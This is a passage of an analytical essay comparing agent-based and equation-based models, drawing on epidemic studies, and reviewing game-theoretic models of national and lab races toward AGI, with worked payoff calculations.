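Explaining the result also gets harder. An evolutionary algorithm may select a combination of six measures because of a quirk in the simulation, and the modeller would have to switch off the measures and mechanisms one by one to find out. The advocates sketch possible models of fairness and existential risk but give no results from running them, so there is no evidence yet on how well this would work.

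Jonas, Echo and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal on the same forum, in *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*. They suggest simulations with up to 100,000 agents, and cite research in which agents built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers with 85 percent accuracy. That study drew on 1,052 people, and there are far fewer frontier labs to learn from. They also propose starting from an outcome, such as a probability of AI takeover above 90 percent, and searching for conditions that produce it. They say this would reduce the computation needed by skipping irrelevant branches, but they do not measure the saving. Such a search could be a good way to discover dangers nobody had thought of, but it would not show how likely they are, because it leaves out the runs that end well.

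## A controlled comparison from the study of epidemics

In 2002, two groups of researchers studied how a city should respond to a terrorist attack with smallpox. Kaplan, Craft and Wein used equations and recommended vaccinating almost everybody. Halloran and colleagues simulated individual people and preferred to trace and vaccinate only those who had been near a patient. The models differed in their inputs as well as their method. Kaplan's covered a city of 10 million with limited capacity to vaccinate, while Halloran's covered 2,000 people with no such limit. When Kaplan's group put Halloran's inputs into their own equations, they got nearly the same results as Halloran, and concluded that the inputs had caused the disagreement.

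Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, cite this dispute as a reason for a more controlled test. They modelled one contagious disease twice, once with equations and once with agents. Both versions had the same inputs, so any difference in the results had to come from the agent version's added detail.

### One disease, two models

The equation version is a standard model called SEIR, which sorts a population of *N* people into four compartments. Susceptible people (*S*) can catch the disease. Exposed people (*E*) have caught it but have no symptoms yet, infectious people (*I*) are visibly ill, and removed people (*R*) have recovered or died. Both exposed and infectious people can pass the disease on, so

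new infections per day = (*c*₁*p*₁*E* + *c*₂*p*₂*I*) × *S*/*N*

where *c* is the number of contacts a person makes each day and *p* is the chance that a contact transmits the disease. An exposed person makes 4 contacts a day with a 5 percent chance of transmission. An infectious person, who is presumably in bed, makes 1.25 contacts with a 6 percent chance. Each phase lasts 15 days on average, so one-fifteenth of the exposed fall ill each day and one-fifteenth of the ill recover. An early case therefore infects 4 × 0.05 × 15 + 1.25 × 0.06 × 15 = 4.125 other people, a figure that epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number, or *R*₀.

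This version treats everybody in a compartment as identical and equally likely to meet anyone else, and it replaces chance with averages. If two people out of 200 start exposed, the equations give 0.396 new infections on the first day.

In the agent version, a whole person either catches the disease that day or doesn't. Each of the 200 people is in one of the four states, and contacts, illnesses and recoveries happen at random, at average rates that match the equations. Rahmandad and Sterman tried five networks of contacts. The fully connected network links everyone to everyone, and in the other four networks people have about ten links on average. The random network places those links by chance. The scale-free network has a few hubs with many links, because newcomers tend to link to people who already have many. The lattice is a ring in which people are linked only to their five nearest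 neighbours on each side, and the small-world network is the same ring with 5 percent of the links redirected to random people.

They ran every network with identical people and again with people whose sociability ranged from 0.25 to 1.75 times the average. In the second case, people with more links also made more contacts. They ran each of the ten resulting conditions 1,000 times and recorded what share of the population caught the disease, when the number of ill people peaked, and how high the peak was.

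### Where the averages agreed

The table compares the equations with the average of the agent runs. (The agent figures are approximate. They come from adding the effect of a quarantine, which Rahmandad and Sterman report, to the results with the quarantine in place.)

| Model | Caught the disease, identical people | Caught the disease, differing people | Day of peak, identical people | Ill at the peak, identical people |
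|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 98% | – | 48 | 27% |
| Agents, fully connected | 97% | 90% | 50 | 29% |
| Agents, random | 93% | 86% | 53 | 27% |
| Agents, scale-free | 90% | 84% | 45 | 27% |
| Agents, small-world | 91% | 83% | 87 | 18% |
| Agents, lattice | 64% | 51% | 84 | 9% |

The equations work well on the first three networks but badly on the lattice, where most of a patient's neighbours have already caught the disease and the infection spreads slowly around the ring. Differences between people speed up the start of an epidemic but reduce its total size. Sociable people catch the disease early and pass it on quickly, but they also recover early, and the people still uninfected have fewer contacts.

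How much these gaps matter depends on how much the agent runs vary. The equations' predicted peak date fell within the range covering 95 percent of agent runs in all ten conditions. Their predicted peak height fell within that range on all but the small-world and lattice networks. The equations did worst on the total number of cases, where their prediction fell outside the range on every network when the modelled people differed from one another.

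Falling inside the range is a fairly lenient test, though. In a version with 800 people, the lattice epidemic peaked on day 154 on average, against day 57 in the equations, and this still counted as agreement because the standard deviation between runs was 124 days. The peak date of a single outbreak would not be enough to reject the equations, but someone deciding how long hospitals have to prepare would still want to know about the average difference of three months.

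The detail mattered much more when the disease was close to dying out. Rahmandad and Sterman halved the contact rates, which lowered *R*₀ to about 2. The equations then predicted that 81 percent of people would catch the disease, while the agent-based model averaged 68 percent in the fully connected network and 13 percent on the lattice. In 44 percent of the lattice runs, the disease reached fewer than a tenth of the population. When they doubled the contact rates, almost everybody caught the disease in every version, so predicting the outcome did not require modelling the network.

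They also varied the population. With 50 people, the runs differed so much that the equations' peak fell inside the 95 percent range in every condition. Yet an average of 80 percent of people caught the disease across all conditions, compared with 87 percent in populations of 800 and 98 percent in the equations. The equations therefore predict the average less accurately for small populations, and the variation between runs makes the error harder to notice.

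### What refitting hid

Epidemiologists usually have to calibrate their models to the cases reported so far. To imitate this, Rahmandad and Sterman treated agent runs as real outbreaks. They picked 200 runs from each condition and refitted the equations to each run, adjusting the two transmission chances and the length of the exposed phase.

The gap almost disappeared. The median fit explained at least 98.5 percent of the variation in the number of recovered people over time in every condition, even on the lattice.

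But the equations matched the lattice by adopting the wrong inputs. In a model of this kind, the share *F* of people who eventually catch the disease determines the reproduction number:

*R*₀ = −ln(1 − *F*) / *F*

For 64 percent of a well-mixed population to catch the disease, the same share as on the lattice, *R*₀ must be −ln(0.36)/0.64 ≈ 1.6. The median fitted value was 1.61, although the true value was 4.125. The fitted model therefore described a mildly contagious disease in a well-mixed population, when the disease was actually highly contagious and the population was clustered.

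A wrong input doesn't matter if the model still predicts a policy's effects correctly, so the researchers tested a quarantine. Contacts begin to fall after two confirmed cases and level off at 15 percent of normal after ten. The table gives the average share of people who catch the disease under the quarantine in five of the ten conditions.

| Population | Agents | Original equations | Refitted equations |
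|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, identical people | 21.5% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| Fully connected, differing people | 24.9% | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| Scale-free, differing people | 24.7% | 19.0% | 6.1% |
| Small-world, identical people | 11.2% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
| Lattice, identical people | 10.2% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Refitting improved the predictions in some populations and made them much worse in others. On the scale-free network with differing people, the refitted equations predicted a quarter of the cases that the agent-based model produced. This is probably because hubs spread the disease widely before officials detect the first cases, while the refitted equations used a low reproduction number estimated from the whole epidemic, including the slow part after the hubs had recovered. Refitting made predictions of the peak's timing and height worse in nearly every condition. Rahmandad and Sterman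 say that they can't yet separate the effect of networks and individual differences from the effect of fitting to single, random outbreaks.

I think this is the paper's most important result for anyone who models AI labs. The usual evidence for an aggregate model is a good fit to the past, but here the fit was excellent and predictions about a policy were still off by a factor of four.

These differences can also reverse a decision. Suppose a quarantine costs $650 per resident and each avoided case is worth $1,000. In the original equations, the quarantine prevents 0.79 cases per resident, worth $790, so the city should go ahead. With agents on a scale-free network, the benefit is $750 if people are identical, which still justifies the quarantine, but $590 if they differ, which does not. If the quarantine cost $300 or $900 per resident, all ten versions and the equations would lead to the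 same decision.

### How to spend a modelling budget

Rahmandad and Sterman describe a trade-off between adding detail to a model and spending the time on sensitivity analysis or a wider *model boundary*. Widening the boundary means calculating things within the model that would otherwise be inputs. For example, a population model might follow every individual but fix the birth rate in advance, which gives it a lot of detail and a narrow boundary. Another might track only the total population but make births depend on food, health care and pollution. A model can have both detail and a wide boundary, limited only by time, money and the difficulty of understanding the result.

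They advise finding out whether the choice of model would change the decision, and don't say that one of these always deserves the money. If the choice would change the decision, policymakers should pay for data that could settle which model is right. If it wouldn't, the simpler model is enough, and the modeller can test it more thoroughly. They considered a full sensitivity analysis of an agent-based model with a realistic population infeasible. A model of nine labs with simple rules needs a manageable number of runs, as the previous section showed, but understanding it still takes work.

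In the study's results, widening the model's boundary made more difference than modelling individual agents, at least for epidemics. The quarantine can also represent frightened people staying at home, a feedback the basic model leaves out. Adding it to the equations cut the share of people who catch the disease from 98 to 19 percent, while replacing the equations with agents cut it to no lower than 51 percent. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers chose how strongly people react, and a weaker reaction would have reduced the share less.

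Experience with COVID-19 supports this. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) studied many research groups' projections of US deaths and found that the better long-term predictions tended to come from models that projected how people would react to the pandemic. This is only a correlation, and such models also had other good features. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that many transmission models substantially overestimated the spread, probably because people and governments changed their behaviour as things got worse. According to *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, most SEIR-type models still assume that people's contacts stay the same throughout an outbreak.

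Modellers also have intermediate options. Those who mainly want to capture chance can keep the compartments and move whole numbers of people between them at random. It is sometimes possible to add clustering to the equations as well. Rahmandad's *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Contagion*, an earlier version of the study, cites equations by Keeling that approximate the effect of local contacts extremely well.

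### When agents are worth the effort

In *Agent-Based Models*, the geographers O'Sullivan, Millington and colleagues (2012) start from Helen Couclelis's doubt that the benefits of modelling complicated decision-makers in a complicated environment outweigh the drawbacks. They share some of her doubt, because people build models when the world is too hard to understand directly, and a model that is equally hard to understand doesn't help.

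They think modelling individual agents is most likely to be worthwhile when actors face different situations, when one actor's decision changes the options open to others, and when the system is medium-sized. In a very large system, averages usually work unless interactions are strong and direct. If every decision is essentially the same, or if decisions don't alter what others face later, they expect a payoff table from game theory to be enough.

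Frontier labs seem to meet all three conditions. They differ in money, chips and access to government, and a release by one lab changes what the others can sell. O'Sullivan and colleagues regard the case for agents as weaker when everyone responds to an overall measure that no individual can move much. Labs may mostly react to shared public information, such as benchmark scores, but with nine labs the leader can move such a measure a great deal.

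They also suggest asking what an agent should represent. If individuals mostly act through institutions, the institutions may be the better agents, just as economists often model firms instead of employees. This supports treating a lab as one agent. It also leaves few enough agents that each one matters, which is part of what makes using agents worthwhile. The drawback is that a modeller may need to recount the history of a particular run to explain how it ended.

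Most of this advice requires knowing the system before modelling it, as the geographers admit. They see little alternative to piloting an agent-based model alongside a simpler one.

### Measles in Kinsale

Hunter, Mac Namee and Kelleher (2018), in *A Comparison of Agent-Based Models and Equation Based Models*, used both kinds of model to simulate measles in 33 Irish towns with between 390 and 9,548 inhabitants. The equation-based model had 61 equations, two for each of 29 age groups (one for vaccinated people and one for unvaccinated) and three for the exposed, infectious and recovered. In the agent-based model, people with individual characteristics moved around a map of their town in two-hour steps and met others on the way. The researchers ran it 200 times for each town, which could take days, while the equations took seconds.

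The versions sometimes gave very different results. In Kinsale, a town of 6,871 people, the equation-based version gave 23 cases and the agent-based version gave 438 on average. In Blarney, the equations gave more cases than the agents, 82 compared with 5.

The researchers then simulated requiring vaccination for all schoolchildren in Kinsale without a medical exemption. In the equation model, cases fell from 23 to 2. In the agent version, the average fell from 438 cases to 129, and the share of runs with an outbreak, meaning two or more cases, fell from 87 to 63 percent. The equations can't be used to calculate that share, because they produce the same single outbreak every time. The share also helps to explain how the policy reduced cases. If outbreaks had only become rarer, the average would have fallen to about 438 × 63/87 = 317 cases, so most of the reduction came from making outbreaks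 smaller.

A town council would find this more useful than a single number, but the comparison is much weaker evidence for agents than it first appears. Rahmandad and Sterman kept the average contact rate the same in both versions. Hunter and colleagues describe no such step, so some of the gap in Kinsale may come from how often the simulated people meet. They also favour agents because a real outbreak is more likely to fall within the agents' range than to match the equations exactly. But the worst run in Kinsale had 655 cases, and a range that wide would include almost any measles outbreak. They did not check either version against a real outbreak. Agents are also not strictly necessary for estimating the probability of an outbreak, since compartments with random transitions would give one too.

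### From patients to labs

Some parts of AI development do resemble contagion. A training technique can leak from one lab to another, and a lab may adopt a safety practice because its competitors have. Rahmandad and Sterman argue that their results extend to the adoption of innovations and to financial panics. For processes like these, it seems reasonable to expect that clustering slows the spread and that well-connected actors speed up its beginning. (A later section looks at how networks affect a model of the AI race itself.)

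The warning about refitting probably applies to models of AI development too. A modeller could fit a single frontier to ten years of AI progress and get a smooth curve that matches the data closely. The fitted speed would include whatever effect competition between labs had during those years. If a policy changed that competition, by merging two labs or cutting one off from chips, the curve might produce a wrong forecast with high confidence, as the refitted equations did for the quarantine.

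The analogy fails because AI labs may act on what they expect. In the quarantine test, people reduce their contacts in response to cases that have already happened, and the virus does not react to an expected quarantine. If a government announced that licences would become compulsory in a year, labs could rush to release their models before the deadline, and each might rush more because it expected the others to. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* notes that agents in the more sophisticated agent-based models can anticipate events, learn by trial and error and imitate each other. But to model this rush, the modeller has to specify what every lab believes about its rivals, and neither of the comparisons above tested a model whose agents anticipate events.

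Anticipation also changes the argument about budgets. An epidemiologist can add fear to a model of a whole population with one extra equation, so breadth and detail compete for the same budget. In a race between AI labs, the most important missing feedback is usually a rival's reaction, so modelling the labs separately also widens the model's boundary. This justifies separating only the actors whose reactions matter, and it does not require thousands of agents or a modern agent-based simulation. Rahmandad points out that Jay Forrester's supply-chain model of 1958 already gave a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer their own information and decision rules, down to the level of departments. Forrester insisted on describing organisations this way instead of treating each one as a single optimiser.

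A bigger problem is the lack of data on AI labs. Epidemics recur, and COVID-19 produced case counts and dated forecasts that researchers could check against later deaths. Doctors can measure how long an illness lasts, so Rahmandad and Sterman left that input out of their fitting. Even so, *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic* reports that agent-based models of disease are often difficult or impossible to fit to data. The refitted equations also failed on the quarantine, even though they had been fitted to the complete record of a finished epidemic, and no modeller of AI labs has data that complete.

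## Two governments as the only players: RAND's model of the race to AGI

The simplest way to model a race between countries is to include only their governments. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) do this in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, an American research organisation that advises policymakers. They model two countries, such as the United States and China, as identical players competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

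Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose once, at the same moment. Firms don't appear, because the researchers assume that governments guide them and can always speed them up by taking resources away from safety. Exactly one country then develops AGI. The model needs four numbers:

- *A* is what AGI is worth to the country that develops it first.
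- *B* is what it is worth to the other country, which can still adopt the technology.
- *x* is the chance that a baseline country wins against an accelerated one, and is less than one half. Countries at the same pace have equal chances.
- *c* is the expected harm from accelerating, for example through loss of control over the AI, new weapons or a war between great powers. Both countries bear this cost in full if either of them accelerates.

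If both countries stay at baseline, each expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Accelerating alone is therefore the better choice if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of winning, multiplied by how much better first place is than second.

If the rival is already accelerating, a country gets *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* by staying at baseline and 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* by accelerating too. The harm *c* is the same in both cases, so however large it is, accelerating is better whenever first place is worth more than second.

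If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, before subtracting any harm.

| Choices | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 4 each |
| One accelerates: the accelerating country | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| One accelerates: the baseline country | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both stayed at baseline. When *c* is 2, a country that expects its rival to stay at baseline prefers to do the same (6 beats 5.6), so mutual baseline becomes a Nash equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too (4 beats 2.4), which makes this a coordination game.

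A stable agreement can still be hard to reach. Accelerating gains a country 1.6 whatever its rival does, and it adds the harm *c* only if the rival would have stayed at baseline. A country should therefore hold back only if *q* × *c* is more than 1.6, where *q* is the probability it gives to its rival staying at baseline. So *q* must be above 80 percent when *c* = 2, but only above 10 percent when *c* = 16. This supports Abraham and colleagues' emphasis on verification, at least when the harm is only moderately above the threshold.

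### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Other two-player models differ from RAND's on when cooperation is possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer restraint if they can rely on each other. They start from the usual assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race would risk a great-power war and a loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy.

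*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a two-player game in which the careful option is not to build at all. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of doom passes 10 percent. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody loses if neither side builds. In RAND's game, AGI arrives even if both countries are careful, so a worse second place makes accelerating more attractive. Both models have two players, but because they define restraint differently, they have different implications for a policymaker worried about coming second.

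The payoff values in all these games are guesses. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) advise readers not to put much weight on anything about their payoffs except the order. The order is enough to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game, but not to calculate that a country needs 80 percent confidence in its rival.

### Playing for many rounds

Countries can change pace as the technology develops, so Abraham and colleagues also let them play repeatedly. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI. Each earns *C* if both are at baseline and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns *F* and the other earns *E*. With probability 1 − *p*, AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs described above.

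Suppose first that each country must keep the same pace throughout. On average there are *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds before AGI arrives, or nine if *p* = 0.9. Mutual baseline is stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

With *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, the left side is 0.6/9 ≈ 0.067, so a careful country must earn at least that much more per round than it would by accelerating alone. With *p* = 0.5, it must earn at least 0.6 more.

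Abraham and colleagues list a high *p* among the conditions that make cooperation easier. That is true in this example, but the effect reverses if accelerating brings in more money along the way, which seems quite possible when labs sell each new model. Suppose *c* = 2 and accelerating alone earns 0.1 more per round than mutual baseline. At *p* = 0.5, the left side is −0.4 and the right side is −0.1, so cooperation is stable. At *p* = 0.9, the left side is −0.044, and cooperation fails because the extra income has more rounds to build up.

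Countries that can react to each other have another option. In a *grim trigger* strategy, both start at baseline, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Rearranging Abraham and colleagues' condition, cooperation lasts if

*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*))(*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*)

When every interim return is zero and *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.9, the inequality becomes 1 > 0.16. The countries cooperate even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a one-round head start matters only if AGI arrives in that round. They cooperate for any *p* above 0.375, provided each country notices when the other accelerates.

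Cooperation is also fragile. It breaks down if accelerating earns 0.1 per round and baseline earns nothing, because the left side then falls to 0.1. The returns from careful development before AGI arrives may therefore matter as much as AGI itself, and they depend heavily on the firms, which the model leaves out.

### What merging the firms costs

The outcome of the one-round game depends on only two quantities, the gain from accelerating (1.6) and the harm *c*. If a policy raised *x* from 0.3 to 0.4, the gain would fall to 0.8. With *c* = 1, this is below the harm, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game.

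Mistakes in a two-player model are also easy to find. The RAND appendix cites the wrong pair of inequalities when it explains why accelerating is always better in the prisoner's dilemma, and a reader can correct this by hand in a few minutes. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), an unreviewed simulation of five unequal countries, reports that −16 of its ten runs ended without a dominant country and attributes this to a small bug. Readers can easily see that this number is impossible, but they might not notice a wrong number that looked plausible.

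Having only two players makes RAND's model clear but limits the questions it can address. It treats the US government and American labs as one player, so it can't represent two labs cutting corners to beat each other while their government wants caution. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that states, firms and researchers run overlapping races with different incentives, and they propose adding private firms and more states in future work.

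A government that cannot control its firms can undo an agreement that both governments want. Suppose *c* = 2 and each country must be 80 percent confident that its rival will stay at baseline. Suppose also that the United States has five labs, each of which independently obeys the government with 95 percent probability, and that one disobedient lab is enough to put the whole country on the accelerated path. The probability that all five obey is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so China should accelerate even if it fully believes the American government's promise. The United States should accelerate in response.

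(The example probably exaggerates, since one small lab may not add much danger. But labs that watch each other might also disobey together.)

RAND's model can take the 77 percent as an input and calculate what follows. It would need separate agents for the labs to derive that number, or to predict how it would change if the government fined disobedient labs or if one lab fell behind.

Several of the limitations that Abraham and colleagues list are unrelated to merging actors. For instance, Abraham and colleagues assume that one country accelerating is as dangerous as two. Suppose instead that the harm is 1 if one country accelerates and 3 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates then gets 3.4 by staying at baseline and 3 by accelerating, so it stays at baseline. If its rival stays at baseline, it still prefers to accelerate, which gives it 6.6 rather than 6. In equilibrium one country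 accelerates and the other stays at baseline, as in the game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken generally unrealistic for AGI within their original model, but this small change produces it without adding any actors.

### Adding time instead of actors

Later two-country models have mostly added events rather than players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes each makes the rivalry worse. Adding shared risks that accumulate could make cooperation possible.

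Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds the time spent on safety research before a country deploys AGI. The probability that AGI is safe after τ years of research is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.2, eight years of research bring π to about 0.8. The country that deploys first (the leader) pays a cost *I*. If AGI is safe, it gets most of the value *V*, and the follower gets a share *S*. If AGI is unsafe, each of them loses *D*, a new quantity unrelated to RAND's interim return.

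Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is in both payoffs, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better if *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), but the leader expects to gain from deploying only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the *suicide region*, where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

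With *I* = 1, *S* = 0, π = 0.8 and *D* = 10, the thresholds are 1.25 and 3.75. If *V* is 3, the leader expects a payoff of −0.6 and the follower −2, so each government would rather lead. Doubling *D* to 20 raises the upper threshold to 6.25 but leaves the lower one at 1.25, so a worse disaster enlarges the suicide region without deterring anyone.

RAND's *c* also drops out once the rival is accelerating, so this need not contradict RAND's result that enough danger makes cooperation stable. Cooperation in RAND's game depends on the possibility that both countries hold back, which Tan's comparison leaves out. If neither country deployed in the example, each would get 0, which is better than −0.6. Tan defends his approach by arguing that RAND models the decision before a race begins, whereas his model starts with the race under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. The disagreement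 is about whether the rival could still hold back at that point, which neither model can settle.

The two models have different policy implications. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. In RAND's model, the same disaster could make cooperation stable just by convincing both countries that *c* is larger than they thought, though they would still have to trust each other. Tan proposes making the leader post money that it forfeits if it deploys unsafely, and sharing the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the prize raises both thresholds to 6.25 and eliminates the suicide region.

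Of Tan's additions, research time affects the thresholds more than uncertainty does. After 20 years of safety research at the same speed, the thresholds are about 1.02 and 1.21, so the suicide region has nearly disappeared. The value *V* also fluctuates randomly over time, but Tan notes that neither threshold depends on how much *V* fluctuates or how fast it grows. Tan leaves the best time to deploy for later work.

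Adding players would not necessarily help either. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's model to any number of players with the same costs and speed of learning, and both thresholds stay the same. Modelling actors separately has little effect here as long as they are identical.

### Making the countries unequal

Small differences between the countries can change the result. Suppose that in RAND's example the harm from accelerated development were 1 for one country and 3 for the other, perhaps because the first thinks it could protect itself better. A modeller who gave both countries the average of 2 would conclude that mutual baseline is stable.

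The less worried country prefers to accelerate whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 6.6 rather than 6 if the rival stays at baseline, and 5 rather than 3.4 if the rival accelerates. The more worried country would stay at baseline if its rival did, but because the rival accelerates, it does too, for a payoff of 3 rather than 1.4. They end up with 5 and 3, when both could have had 6. Mutual baseline is stable only if *c* exceeds 1.6 for both countries, so the modeller needs the lower of the two values of *c*, and the average is misleading.

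The appropriate policy also changes. If both countries had *c* = 2, inspections would be enough if they convinced each country that the other was holding back. With costs of 1 and 3, inspections alone achieve nothing, because the less worried country would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival would not. That country needs a reward for restraint, or a penalty for accelerating, worth more than 0.6. The other country could afford to pay it 1, which would leave them with 7 and 5, assuming a payment is worth the same to both.

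In Tan's model, by contrast, unequal losses from disaster would not change when each country wants to lead. Each compares leading with following using its own *D*, which still cancels. What does matter is whether a country thinks it is better at safety than its rival. Suppose each believes that its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. Leading now also seems to reduce the chance of disaster, and the threshold for deploying falls to

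(1 − 10 × 0.05)/0.8 = 0.625

which is half of what it was. If *D* doubles to 20, the threshold falls to zero. The size of the disaster had no effect on the decision when the countries were identical, and now a bigger disaster makes them deploy sooner. Tan calls this the saviour's trap.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is a preprint that builds partly on RAND's model and lets one state be ahead of the other. Each state can race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible. A pausing state can still win, but is less likely to. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 in the most hostile case.

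Suppose catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, and the states are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires. If they are equally advanced, they face a coordination game in which each gets 0.50 when both pause, and a state that races alone gets 0.45. Suppose instead that one state leads and has an 88 percent chance of winning when both choose the same pace. If the laggard races, the leader gets 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing, so it pauses. If the leader pauses, the laggard gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing, so it races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome *subversion*. It cannot be the only equilibrium between identical countries, because swapping their roles would give another one.

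These changes add few inputs. If RAND's two countries differed in every respect, the model would need ten numbers instead of four: separate values of *A*, *B* and *c* for each country, and a probability of winning for each of the four combinations of pace. A modeller could still solve it by hand, though the ten numbers would be hard to estimate for AGI. Roussel and colleagues also want to model politics within each state, because a ruling party facing an election may act against the country's long-term interest, but they warn that additions like this could make the model more opaque and less widely applicable.

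## Labs as separate players with explicit utilities

RAND's game leaves out races between labs in the same country. In other models, each lab is a player with an explicit utility function. These labs usually want to win, and their efforts to win raise the chance of a disaster that harms all of them.

### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team draws a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

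A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, suggests that enmity might be lower because the advantage of being first may be small, or because a disaster may threaten a wider economy that the losing firms care about.

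Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower gets (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then also its payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or

*s* > Δ/*e*

so the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e* and no more. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.5, it is 40 percent.

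A third team further behind makes no difference here, because it would have to cut its safety even more to win. But having more teams makes a close race more likely. If capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, the average gap between the top two of *n* teams is μ/(*n* + 1).

Now suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level. A team that raises *s* slightly gains in the 1/*n* of cases where it wins, but it wins less often and loses *e* × *s* for each win it gives up. These effects balance at *s* = μ/(*ne*). The table uses μ = 1 and *e* = 1.

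| Teams | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 9 | 89% | 90% |

*Racing to the precipice* calls the harmful effect of information surprising. That effect may not carry over to other models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

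The effects of enmity and the number of teams appear even when nobody knows who is ahead, so they don't require any differences between teams. But when capabilities are public, the size of the lead determines the risk. Two equal teams take no precautions at all, because neither has a lead it could give up for safety, so a model that replaced a leader and a follower with two average teams would predict certain disaster.

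### Spending on safety and performance

Labs can also buy their position in the race. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each lab buys computing power at a price *r* per unit and divides it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ). These produce

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how well each kind scales with computing power. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A lab wins with probability *q*, its share of the total performance of all labs. It avoids causing a disaster with probability *s*/(1 + *s*), so *s* = 3 means 75 percent. In the main version any lab can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so the chance σ that nothing goes wrong is the product of these probabilities. Each lab's expected payoff is

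σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

where the prize is worth 1 and *d* is what a disaster costs the lab.

Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve this with algebra in general, so they compute the equilibrium by repeated best response. The program starts with a guess at every lab's spending, finds the best spending for each lab if the others kept to that guess, and uses the answers as the next guess. When the spending levels stop changing, no lab can gain by changing only its own spending, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. The levels aren't guaranteed to stop changing, but Jensen and colleagues report that the method works well in practice.

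Some cases can be checked by hand, such as two identical labs with *A* = 3, *B* = 1, α = β = ½, θ = 1 and *d* = 0. In equilibrium each lab spends equally on safety and performance, which gives *s* = 3. Each lab avoids a disaster with probability 0.75, so both do with probability 0.75² ≈ 0.56, and the chance of disaster is 44 percent.

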